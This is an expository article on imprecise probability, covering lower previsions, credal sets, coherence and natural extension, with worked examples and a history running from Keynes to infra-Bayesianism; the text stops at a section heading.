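# Lower previsions, credal sets and infra-Bayesian beliefs: holding some expectations without a full joint distribution

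## Expectations, joint distributions and agents who cannot compute them all

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical models of belief for agents without an exact probability for some of the things they care about. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a committee. In the standard model, Bayesianism, an agent has one number between 0 and 1 for every event it can consider, and a fixed rule for revising those numbers given new evidence. An imprecise model can instead use an interval, a pair of buying and selling prices, or a set of probability distributions. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers all use such models (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, extends the idea to agents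 that act, observe the results and learn from them.

### Gambles, trajectories and the joint distribution

Suppose a museum plans to win a grant, borrow a famous painting, and draw ten thousand visitors to an exhibition. Each of these three steps succeeds (S) or fails (F), and any combination is possible because the exhibition can open without the grant or the painting. This gives eight complete sequences, from SSS to FFF, each called a trajectory.

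A gamble is a bounded payoff that depends on how things turn out, measured in units of utility, so that every further unit is worth the same to the agent. One gamble on the museum's plan pays one unit for each step that succeeds; call it N. Another, call it A, pays one unit if all three steps succeed and nothing otherwise. The expectation of a gamble $f$ is its average payoff, weighted by probability:

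$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the trajectories and $p(\omega)$ is the probability of $\omega$. For a gamble like A, which pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the expectation is the probability of the event.

A joint distribution gives one probability to every trajectory. Here is one the museum's director might hold:

| Trajectory | SSS | SSF | SFS | SFF | FSS | FSF | FFS | FFF |
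|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Payoff of N | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Everything else follows by addition and division. The three steps succeed with probability 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65. The expectation of N is 2.05 and that of A is 0.40. If the director learns that the first two steps have succeeded, the probability of the third rises to 0.40/0.55, about 0.73. This last calculation uses conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, which divides the probability that both events occur by the probability of the event observed. An agent with a joint distribution can apply the rule to any observation it gave a nonzero probability.

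The table has eight entries but only seven free numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. A plan with $n$ such steps has $2^n$ trajectories, so a perfect Bayesian holds $2^n - 1$ numbers for it. That is 1,023 numbers for ten steps and more than a billion for thirty. For three hundred steps, which is not a long plan if each step takes a day, it is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

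In practice nobody writes out such a table. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur 2026) describes how people usually learn probabilities for single variables and conditional probabilities directly, then combine them into a joint distribution, often with the help of independence assumptions. If the museum's three steps are independent, their three success probabilities are enough. But independence is a substantial claim about the world. With success probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65, it makes the chance that everything succeeds 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.32, where the table has 0.40. The two distributions give the same probability for each step. They also give the same value for N, 2.05, because the expected number of successes is the sum of the step probabilities. But they give different values for A, so a director who is confident about each step but has no idea how the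 steps are related can work out what N is worth but not what A is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when the evidence doesn't show how events are related, any single probability function goes beyond it.

An agent may want to commit to some expectations, leave the rest open, and still act well. The director, for example, would like to put a price on N, decline to put an exact price on A, and still make sensible decisions about the exhibition. Whether this works depends partly on why the expectation of A is open.

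### Why an expectation might be open

An agent may seem to lack a definite expectation for a quantity for any of three reasons. The evidence may not determine one. The evidence, or logic alone, may determine one that the agent has not worked out. Or the agent may have one that an observer, possibly the agent itself through introspection, has not managed to elicit. People often confuse these cases, which need different remedies.

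Quaeghebeur gives a small medical example of missing evidence. A sample of eight people contains three with blood group A, two with B, one with AB and two with O. Treatment 1 has effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 in those groups, and Treatment 2 has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. If the sample frequencies are taken as probabilities, Treatment 2 is slightly better, with an expected effectiveness of 0.4625 against 0.45. If the clinic instead used a cheaper test that cannot tell A from B, it would know only that five of the eight have one or the other. The expected effectiveness of either treatment could then be anywhere from 0.425 to 0.4875. Treatment 1 is better if B is the more common of the two groups, and Treatment 2 is better if A is. Further reasoning cannot settle which treatment is better, because the information needed was never collected.

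The philosopher Isaac Levi called a belief of this kind indeterminate. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Levi argued that an agent can see its own state of belief clearly and still judge that an exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". More recently, Clifton gives an everyday example in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*: no one says that the chance of rain is 0.50496847. Clifton argues that once we grant that some beliefs shouldn't be arbitrarily precise, we only disagree about how imprecise they should be.

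A committed Bayesian's most familiar reply is to spread probability evenly when nothing favours one possibility over another, but the result depends on how one describes the quantity. Suppose we know only that a journey of one mile takes between one and two hours. An even spread over the time gives a probability of 1/3 that it takes less than an hour and twenty minutes. An even spread over the speed, which is the reciprocal of the time, gives the same outcome a probability of 1/2. The Stanford entry credits this style of argument to Chandler and notes a real pair of such variables in climate models, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls.

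A better reply is that a precise Bayesian can represent the difference between much evidence and little by how stable a probability is. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about a coin may both give heads a probability of 1/2, but one more toss will hardly change the first person's probability and will change the second person's much more. This seems right, but the difference lies in the probabilities of later tosses given earlier ones, and so in the joint distribution over whole sequences of tosses. The reply therefore works for an agent that already has a joint distribution, when the question is whether an agent needs one.

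The second reason an expectation may be open is that the agent hasn't finished computing it. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and holds $200 otherwise. A real person can have all the information needed to find the digit and still not know what the box is worth. The standard model cannot represent this because its states of the world are logically consistent, so the digit is the same in all of them. If that digit isn't a 1, the box pays $200 in every state and is indistinguishable from $200 in cash.

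Replacing one distribution with a set of distributions does not fix this, since every distribution over consistent states gives the true digit probability 1. To stay undecided about a digit, an agent has to allow for impossible states. Lipman infers these states from the person's preferences. If someone takes the $100, the model of that person includes a state in which the box is empty. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard axioms, suspected in 1967 that no improvement in this direction could avoid paradox, but admitted he had no proof.

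The museum's director faces a milder form of the problem. For a thirty-step plan, the director might have good probabilities for each step given the steps before it, and a payoff that depends irregularly on the whole history. The director's beliefs then determine the expectation, but computing it could mean adding up a billion terms. Size is a related obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts a player who can hold every possible video game in mind with an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The second agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about that world, let alone many hypotheses with a probability for each.

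The third reason is that nobody has yet elicited the exact probability. The statistician I. J. Good compared the mind to a black box that contains exact probabilities but outputs only comparisons, such as "rain is more likely than snow". It isn't clear whether Good thought the probabilities inside were real or merely convenient. In this picture, the set contains the distributions an observer has not ruled out, and one of them is the right one. Levi used the word "imprecise" only for this case. Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, distinguishes strict Bayesians, who hold that probability judgment is always numerically determinate even if the agent can represent it only roughly, from quasi-Bayesians, who allow the judgment itself to be indeterminate.

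The two readings, that a probability is merely unelicited or that it is indeterminate, can lead to different predictions about behaviour, as a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg clearly shows. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires blue to be more probable than red. No distribution fits both preferences, as one would if these people were maximising expected utility with exact but unelicited probabilities. It is less clear how much this reveals about what they actually believe. Some experiments find the pattern to be rarer than its fame suggests, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it as ordinary suspicion of anyone who offers a bet.

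Unfinished calculation doesn't clearly fit either of Levi's two categories. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* uses a slightly different pair, indeterminacy and incompleteness, and classes limits of computation as incompleteness, along with failures of introspection. In the wider field, "imprecise probability" covers all of these.

Peter Walley, the statistician whose 1991 book gave the field its name and main theory, drew a distinction independent of Levi's. A model is exhaustive if it captures all of an agent's dispositions to bet, and non-exhaustive if it captures only some. Suppose the director is on record as willing to buy the gamble A at any price below 0.30 and sell it at any price above 0.45. If the record is exhaustive, the director will neither buy nor sell at 0.38. If it is non-exhaustive, the director may be willing to buy at 0.38 even though the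 record doesn't include it. Walley thought that most models are non-exhaustive. That is the natural reading for an agent that has considered a few gambles and expects to consider more, because it can later narrow the gap between its buying and selling prices without retracting anything.

### Expectation as the starting point

Most textbooks define probabilities first and compute expectations from them. The theory of imprecise probability usually starts with expectations, following Bruno de Finetti. His basic concept was an agent's prevision for a gamble, which is the price the agent considers fair whether it is buying or selling. The probability of an event is then the fair price of a gamble that pays 1 if the event happens.

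Whether one starts from probabilities of events or from expectations matters only when some of the numbers are left open. Suppose experience with similar exhibitions has convinced the director that the expected number of successful steps is exactly 2, and of nothing else. This is compatible with a plan in which exactly two steps always succeed, and with one in which all three succeed with probability 2/3 and all three fail otherwise. Probabilities of events, even given as intervals, cannot express this commitment. If one keeps only the range of probabilities that it allows for each event, a plan that goes SSF with probability 0.9 and SSS with probability 0.1 stays inside every range, although its expected number of successes is 2.1.

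This is why the theory centers on prices for gambles. De Finetti assigned each gamble a single fair price, which the later theory replaces with two. The lower prevision is the highest price below which the agent is committed to buying the gamble, and the upper prevision is the lowest price above which the agent is committed to selling it. When the two are equal, their shared value is de Finetti's fair price.

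### From Keynes to infra-Bayesianism

The idea that some probabilities have no exact value is usually traced to John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921), though Miranda finds hints of it in Bernoulli and Lambert. Keynes argued that we can rank some pairs of probabilities without being able to measure the difference, and that we cannot rank other pairs at all. He considered probability a logical relation between propositions, not a strength of belief, so it is uncertain whether he would have liked later theories of imprecise probability. Bernard Koopman formalized Keynes's partial ranking around 1940.

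The betting side of the theory developed separately. In 1961 C. A. B. Smith let the odds at which a person will bet on an event differ from the odds at which they will bet against it. Good published the black-box picture a year later. In 1975 Peter Williams rebuilt de Finetti's theory with lower and upper previsions in place of fair prices, which Miranda counts as the first attempt at a detailed study. Levi had been arguing since 1974 that a rational agent's state of belief can be a set of probability distributions, which he called a credal set. Lower previsions, read as buying prices, and credal sets turned out to describe much the same thing.

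Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) unified this work around coherence, a consistency requirement on an agent's prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* suggests that much recent philosophy on the subject mostly elaborates on Walley's ideas, though philosophers have seldom engaged with the book. Walley (1996) argued that lower previsions are the most widely applicable of the measures of uncertainty then available for expert systems, partly because the others can be treated mathematically as special cases. A society for the field formed in 2002. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (January 2025) extends the case for imprecision to ethics, arguing that if beliefs about the far future are indeterminate, we may be clueless about whether our actions make it better or worse.

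Kosoy and Appel came to the same mathematics from learning theory. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent much smaller than its environment cannot rely on this assumption. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) proposes imprecise probability as a solution. A hypothesis can then describe some features of the environment and leave the others open, so it can be true without being complete. The original posts represent such hypotheses by infradistributions, a generalisation of credal sets. They also use notation that Kosoy and Appel have since dropped, and beginners are now advised, in a note at the top, to start elsewhere. A later series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, uses only ordinary credal sets for simplicity.

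## Lower previsions and credal sets

For the gamble A, which pays one unit if all three steps of the museum's plan succeed, the director's lower prevision is 0.30 and the upper prevision is 0.45. An agent that buys a gamble $f$ for $\mu$ ends up with the payoff $f-\mu$, and one that sells it ends up with $\mu-f$, so in general

$$\underline{P}(f)=\sup\{\mu : \text{the agent accepts } f-\mu\}, \qquad \overline{P}(f)=\inf\{\mu : \text{the agent accepts } \mu-f\}$$

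The sup of a set of numbers is its least upper bound, and the inf is its greatest lower bound. The definition uses them instead of the maximum and minimum because it leaves open what the agent does at the limit. For example, the director will pay 0.2999 for A, but may or may not pay 0.30.

An agent that has stated its buying prices for all gambles has also stated its selling prices. Selling $f$ for $\mu$ gives the payoff $\mu-f$. Buying the gamble $-f$, which reverses every gain and loss, for the price $-\mu$ gives exactly the same payoff, so an agent that cares only about payoffs should accept both deals or neither. Hence

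$$\underline{P}(-f)=\sup\{-\mu : \text{the agent accepts } \mu-f\}=-\inf\{\mu : \text{the agent accepts } \mu-f\}=-\overline{P}(f)$$

and so $\overline{P}(f)=-\underline{P}(-f)$. For an event, the upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability that the event doesn't happen. By agreeing to sell A at any price above 0.45, the director has also agreed to pay any price below 0.55 for a gamble that pays one unit if some step fails.

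De Finetti's theory of fair prices also needs the assumption that an agent unwilling to buy a gamble at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* identifies this assumption as the point where Smith and Walley disagreed with him. Without it, the director can refuse both to buy and to sell A at 0.38.

### Sure loss and coherence

Miranda judges whether a list of prices makes sense using three assumptions about which transactions an agent accepts. First, the agent rejects any transaction that loses utility in every outcome. Second, if it accepts a transaction, it also accepts any other that yields at least as much utility in every outcome. Third, it accepts sums and positive multiples of the transactions it accepts. The third assumption is reasonable only because payoffs are in units of utility. With money, it holds roughly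 when the stakes are small compared with what the agent already owns.

In Miranda's example, Jack is a game-show contestant who draws one ball from an urn. Prize $f_1$ pays 10,000 euros if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Prize $f_2$, on the same draw, pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Jack decides that he would pay up to 5,000 for $f_1$ and up to 5,500 for $f_2$. Each price looks harmless on its own, but if he buys both prizes at those prices, he spends 10,500 euros and gets back 10,000 on green or red and 9,000 on black, so he loses at least 500 euros whichever ball he draws.

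A lower prevision avoids sure loss if no combination of purchases does this. For every finite list of priced gambles $f_1,\dots,f_n$, with repeats allowed,

$$\sup_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\big]\ge 0$$

Jack then lowers his buying price for $f_2$ to 4,000 euros, and says he would sell it for anything above 6,000 but not for less. The table below shows his gain from each deal, with an extra row for a sale he says he would refuse.

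| Deal | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $f_1$ for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Buy $f_2$ for 4,000 | −4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sell $f_2$ for 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | −3,000 |
| Sell $f_2$ for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

No combination of the deals Jack now accepts is certain to lose money. But selling $f_2$ for 5,000 is at least as good as buying $f_1$ for 5,000 on every colour, and better on black. Jack accepts the purchase, so he is already committed to accepting the sale, and his stated limit of 6,000 is too high.

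Coherence rules out this kind of oversight too. For all non-negative whole numbers $n$ and $m$, and all priced gambles $f_0,f_1,\dots,f_n$,

$$\sup_{\omega}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\big]-m\big[f_0(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_0)\big]\Big)\ge 0$$

Setting $m=0$ gives the condition for avoiding sure loss. If the inequality fails for some positive $m$, buying $m$ copies of $f_0$ at slightly more than $\underline{P}(f_0)$ is at least as good in every outcome as a set of purchases the agent already accepts. The agent should therefore be willing to pay more for $f_0$ than the limit it gave. Natural extension, the procedure for working out what a list of prices implies, would correct Jack's selling price to 5,000.

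The same checks apply to probability intervals for events. Miranda (2012), in *Coherent lower previsions*, considers someone who gives four possible winners of a tennis tournament (Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and anyone else) lower probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05. These sum to 1.05, so this person would pay more than one unit for four bets of which exactly one will pay one unit. Lowering Nadal to 0.15 and Djokovic to 0.30 removes the sure loss. But if the upper probability for Nadal is 0.25, the prices are still incoherent. The person would pay 0.80 in total for bets on the other three, which is the same deal as selling a bet on Nadal for 0.20, less than the stated 0.25.

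When the agent has priced a linear space of gambles, meaning a collection that contains all sums and multiples of its members, coherence is equivalent to three axioms:

$$\underline{P}(f)\ge\inf f \qquad \text{(accepting sure gains)}$$
$$\underline{P}(\lambda f)=\lambda\,\underline{P}(f)\ \text{ for } \lambda>0 \qquad \text{(positive homogeneity)}$$
$$\underline{P}(f+g)\ge\underline{P}(f)+\underline{P}(g) \qquad \text{(superadditivity)}$$

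The agent pays at least the worst payoff, doubles its price when the stakes double, and pays at least as much for a bundle as for its parts separately. The last condition allows imprecision. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might pay nothing for a bet that returns one unit on heads and nothing for the same bet on tails, yet should pay up to one unit for both together, because one of them is certain to win. With de Finetti's fair prices, the price of a bundle always equals the sum of the prices of its parts.

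Superadditivity excludes some rules that look sensible. For example, a rule in one of Miranda's exercises prices every gamble halfway between its worst and best payoffs. It satisfies the other two axioms, but with three possible outcomes it prices a one-unit bet on each outcome at 0.5. The three bets then cost 1.5 units in total, although together they always pay exactly 1.

Buying and selling prices also have to pass the test together. Miranda's survey has an example with four gambles on five outcomes:

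| Gamble | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $g_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| $g_3$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $g_4$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero is a coherent buying price for all four, and also a coherent selling price for all four. But an agent that treats zero as the fair price will trade in both directions, so it can buy $g_1$ and $g_2$, sell $g_3$ and $g_4$, and lose exactly one unit in every outcome.

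Coherence is a weak requirement, since it concerns only whether an agent's prices agree with each other. An agent that never pays more for a gamble than its worst possible payoff is coherent, however much evidence it has ignored. Miranda therefore treats coherence as necessary for rationality and leaves room for further principles such as symmetry.

### The distributions that fit

Each buying price rules out some probability distributions. If Jack will pay anything below 5,000 euros for $f_1$, we can take him to think that its expectation is at least 5,000. The credal set of a lower prevision contains every distribution that respects all the prices in this way:

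$$\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})=\{p : E_p(f)\ge\underline{P}(f)\ \text{for every priced gamble } f\}$$

Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, writes the credal set for a version of Jack's urn as the solutions of two linear inequalities. Let $g$, $r$ and $b$ be the probabilities of green, red and black. In thousands of euros, Jack's prices of 5,000 and 4,000 require $10g+5r\ge 5$ and $5r+9b\ge 4$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, these simplify to $g\ge b$ and $r+5b\ge 4g$. The solutions form a four-sided region with these corners:

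| Green | Red | Black | Expectation of $f_1$ | Expectation of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 | 5,556 | 4,000 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

An expectation always takes its lowest and highest values at corners. The lowest values are 5,000 for $f_1$ and 4,000 for $f_2$, which are Jack's buying prices. The highest value for $f_2$ is 5,000, which is the selling price he should have given instead of 6,000. His original price of 5,500 for $f_2$ would have required $7b\ge 11g+r$, which holds only if black is more probable than green. His price for $f_1$ requires green to be at least as probable as black, so no distribution fits both prices.

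These are instances of a general result, the lower envelope theorem. In the form Miranda gives it, a lower prevision avoids sure loss exactly when its credal set is non-empty, and it is coherent exactly when, for every priced gamble,

$$\underline{P}(f)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})}E_p(f)$$

One half of the claim about sure loss is easy to prove. If some distribution $p$ fits the prices, every purchase at a stated price has a non-negative expected gain under $p$, and so does every sum of such purchases. A sum with a non-negative expected gain can't lose money in every outcome.

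For the converse, suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Each combination of purchases is then a point with one coordinate for the gain in each outcome. These points form a convex cone, meaning that it contains all sums and positive multiples of its points. If the prices avoid sure loss, no point in the cone has all negative coordinates, so a flat surface through the origin separates the cone from the all-negative region. The coefficients in the surface's equation, rescaled to sum to 1, are a probability distribution that fits every price.

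Coherent lower previsions defined on all gambles correspond one to one with closed convex sets of distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. With infinitely many outcomes, the distributions may have to be only finitely additive, meaning that the addition rule for probabilities holds for finite collections of events but can fail for infinite ones.

The theorem also applies when the outcomes are whole trajectories, in which case the members of the credal set are joint distributions. Suppose the director treats 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65 as fair prices for one-unit bets on the three steps, and keeps the buying and selling limits of 0.30 and 0.45 for A. The eight-entry joint distribution given earlier belongs to the credal set because it matches the three step probabilities and gives A a probability of 0.40. The distribution that treats the steps as independent also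 belongs, with A at about 0.32. Other members put A at exactly 0.30 or 0.45, so the prices are coherent.

The director doesn't have to choose among these distributions, or even write one down. But at least one joint distribution must fit the director's prices, because otherwise some combination of accepted bets would lose money for certain. The list of prices may be short even when the joint distribution would have $2^{300}$ entries, but checking that some distribution fits the prices can be hard for long plans.

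### From events to desirable gambles

Probability intervals for events could not express the director's belief that the expected number of successful steps is 2. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) shows that losing information in this way can change the price of a gamble. In its example, a home team can win, draw or lose a football match. Someone judges that the team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability distributions consistent with these judgements form a triangle. At its corners, the probabilities of a win, draw and loss are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

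Suppose this person reports only a probability interval for each result: 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. These intervals also allow a distribution that gives a draw 1/2, a win 1/3 and a loss 1/6, which makes a draw more likely than a win. Consider a gamble that pays one unit for a win and costs one unit for a draw. Its lower expectation is 0 under the original judgments, but −1/6 if we know only the intervals. The intervals don't preserve the judgment that a win is at least as likely as a draw. A lower prevision can express this judgment directly as a price of at least 0 for the gamble.

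Some formulas compute expectations from lower probabilities alone, but they can give wrong answers. The best known is the Choquet integral. For a count, it adds the lower probabilities that the count is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. Walley applies it to two fair coin tosses, where the result of one may influence the other in an unknown way. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2 and that of two heads is 0, so the formula gives the number of heads a lower expectation of 1/2. But the expected number of heads is exactly 1, because each toss contributes 1/2 however the two are related.

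A lower prevision records how much an agent would pay for each gamble. A set of desirable gambles records something more basic, namely which gambles the agent would accept for free. Call the set $\mathcal{D}$. Walley's axioms exclude from $\mathcal{D}$ any gamble that might lose and can't win, and include any gamble that might win and can't lose. They also require $\mathcal{D}$ to contain the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of a member. The lower prevision follows from $\mathcal{D}$ as the most that one can subtract from a gamble while keeping it desirable:

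$$\underline{P}(f)=\sup\{\mu : f-\mu\in\mathcal{D}\}$$

A credal set determines whether a gamble is desirable unless the gamble's lower expectation is exactly zero. For example, a bet that pays one unit if an event of probability zero happens, and nothing otherwise, has the same expectation as no bet under every distribution in the credal set. But it can't lose and might conceivably win, so it is surely worth having. In a less extreme case, a gamble on Walley's coin pays two units for two heads, loses one unit for two tails, and pays nothing if the tosses differ. Its expectation is 1/2 if the tosses always match and 0 if they always differ. Two agents with the same credal set and the same prices can disagree about whether to accept this gamble, and only their sets of desirable gambles show the difference. The difference also matters if the agents later observe an event to which they had given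 a lower probability of zero.

Walley concludes that desirable gambles, or the equivalent preference rankings of gambles, may be the best foundation for a general theory. Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Conglomerable coherence*, call desirable gambles more general and fundamental than lower previsions, and arguably easier to work with. But Walley also thinks lower previsions are adequate in the great majority of applications where the utilities are known, so for most purposes one can use whichever is more convenient.

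### Prices or a committee

The account so far starts from prices and uses the credal set to describe them. Many philosophers start from the set instead. On a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to James Joyce, who credits Adam Elga, an agent's credal set is like a committee. Each member has a definite opinion about everything, and the agent believes whatever the members agree on. This fits Levi's view that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a group, and it doesn't require the agent to be willing to bet.

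The philosopher Jon Williamson objects to the betting reading. He thinks a single fair price is a meaningful standard for a degree of belief, because an agent that has to name one reveals something about what it thinks. One-sided prices, he argues, reveal much less, since someone might refuse all bets except at extremely favourable odds, whatever they believe. This seems right as a point about evidence. The theory assumes a risk-neutral agent, so within the theory a low buying price can't come from a general dislike of gambling. But an observer who sees only the price can't check that assumption.

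Mark Kaplan replies that the forced number isn't informative either, since someone who says 0.8 only because they had to say something may have had no reason for choosing 0.8. Bradley (2012) takes this further in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*. If people could bet only at prices of 0 or 1, anyone who avoided sure loss would look certain about everything, but nobody would conclude that they were.

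Bradley mainly argues against the claim that imprecise agents are open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. One marble is drawn, and each winning bet pays 1 unit. A very cautious agent will pay nothing for a bet on yellow or for a bet on blue. Suppose we also require the agent to take one side of every bet. Since it won't pay 0.1 for yellow, it has to pay 0.9 for "not yellow", and likewise 0.9 for "not blue". It will also readily pay 0.6 for "not red". The three bets cost 2.4 units and exactly two of them will win, so the agent loses 0.4.

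The loss depends on requiring the agent to take a side, which is de Finetti's extra assumption. Bradley argues that this requirement is reasonable for an agent who refuses a bet because the evidence counts against it, but not for one who refuses because there is hardly any evidence. I find no gap in this argument, because the lower envelope theorem guarantees that coherent one-sided prices never produce a sure loss.

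Bradley treats the highest price an agent will pay as a measure of its willingness to bet, and the set of distributions as its belief, so the set can contain information that no price reveals. Suppose we know that a coin is strongly biased but not in which direction. The distributions that fit our evidence give heads a probability near 0 or near 1. A convex set that contains both kinds must also contain one that gives heads a probability of 1/2, which our evidence rules out.

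Averaging can also fail to preserve agreement about how events are related. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two committee members both think that events $X$ and $Y$ are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The equal-weight average of their distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2, so independence would require a probability of 1/4 for both events, but the average gives 5/18. A convex credal set that includes both members' distributions therefore also includes distributions under which $X$ and $Y$ are not independent.

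Walley replies that convexity makes no practical difference as long as behaviour depends only on the set, because a set and its convex hull give the same prices and the same preferences between gambles. This answers the objection on the betting reading but not on the committee reading, where "these events are independent" is a belief even if no single price expresses it.

Williamson raises a further objection that applies to both readings. In *How uncertain do we need to be?* (2014; abstract in the University of Kent's *Foundations of Probability Articles*), he argues that however a forecaster expresses uncertainty, there are good reasons to express a further level of it. If a probability of 0.38 is too exact, the bounds 0.30 and 0.45 may be too. He would stop this escalation by tying uncertainty to what the agent's language can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic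 answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. This is a fair defence of credal sets as models, but it gives no reason to think their exact boundaries correspond to anything in the agent.

The two readings also differ in what an agent must hold. Under the betting reading, it holds a list of prices, which can be as short as it likes. Under the committee reading, taken literally, it must hold many complete joint distributions, and even one may be too large to store. An agent much smaller than its world can represent such a committee only by a short description that picks out the members, such as a few prices or the statement that two steps are independent.

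## What a few committed expectations imply about everything else

An agent that has priced a few gambles has also restricted what it can coherently pay for others. Natural extension gives these prices, just as it gave the correction to Jack's selling price in Miranda's game show. Jack will pay up to 5,000 euros for the prize $f_1$ and up to 4,000 for $f_2$. The host now offers him a third prize, $f_3$, which pays 2,000 for a green ball, 3,000 for a red one and 4,000 for a black one. It always pays at least 2,000, so Jack should be willing to pay that much for it.

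Jack's price for $f_2$ commits him to paying up to 2,800 euros for $f_3$. If he bought a one-fifth share of $f_2$ at his own limit, he would lose 800 euros on green, gain 200 on red and gain 1,000 on black. If he bought $f_3$ for 2,800 euros, the results on green and red would be the same, but he would gain 1,200 on black. Jack accepts the first deal, so he has to accept the second, which is at least as good on every colour. No combination of his existing deals justifies a higher price for $f_3$.

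Jack's credal set gives the same number. At its four corners, the expectation of $f_3$ is 3,000, 2,800, about 2,889 and 3,000. The lowest of these is his buying price and the highest is his selling price. The selling price also follows from a hedge, because selling $f_3$ for 3,000 is the same deal as buying a fifth of $f_1$ for 1,000.

### Hedges and joint distributions

Both calculations are linear programs, which means that they make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible while the unknowns satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Let $g_1,\dots,g_k$ be the gambles the agent has priced and $f$ the new one. In the first program, the unknowns are the probabilities of the outcomes, or of whole trajectories if the gambles depend on those:

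$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p}\sum_\omega p(\omega)f(\omega)\quad\text{where } p(\omega)\ge 0,\ \ \sum_\omega p(\omega)=1,\ \ \sum_\omega p(\omega)g_i(\omega)\ge\underline{P}(g_i)$$

In the second, the unknowns are a price $\mu$ and a stake $\lambda_i$ on each gamble the agent has already priced:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\max_{\mu,\lambda}\ \mu\quad\text{where } \lambda_i\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ f(\omega)-\mu\ge\sum_{i}\lambda_i\big[g_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(g_i)\big]\ \text{ for every }\omega$$

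The stakes describe a hedge, a package of deals the agent already accepts that never pays more than $f-\mu$. No hedge can justify a price above the first program's answer. Under any distribution that fits the prices, the right-hand side of the last inequality has an expectation of at least zero, so the expectation of $f$ is at least $\mu$. With finitely many outcomes, the duality theorem for linear programs implies that the best hedge justifies a price equal to the lowest expectation.

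This holds only if the agent's prices avoid sure loss. If they don't, the first program has no solution, and in the second the agent can "justify" any price by adding large enough multiples of the losing combination. Miranda therefore recommends checking for sure loss before working out anything else.

In *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig call methods of the second kind direct because they work with the agent's commitments and never introduce unknown probabilities. An agent that has only prices can therefore reason about a new gamble using only deals. But the hedge has to hold on every trajectory, so when a long plan gives the first program too many unknowns, it also gives the second too many conditions.

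The second program will be familiar to traders, who price an option by finding one portfolio of other assets that never pays more than the option and another that never pays less. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, argues that de Finetti's 1931 paper, better known as a founding text of subjectivism about probability, already contained the foundations of this arbitrage theory.

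### De Finetti's fundamental theorem

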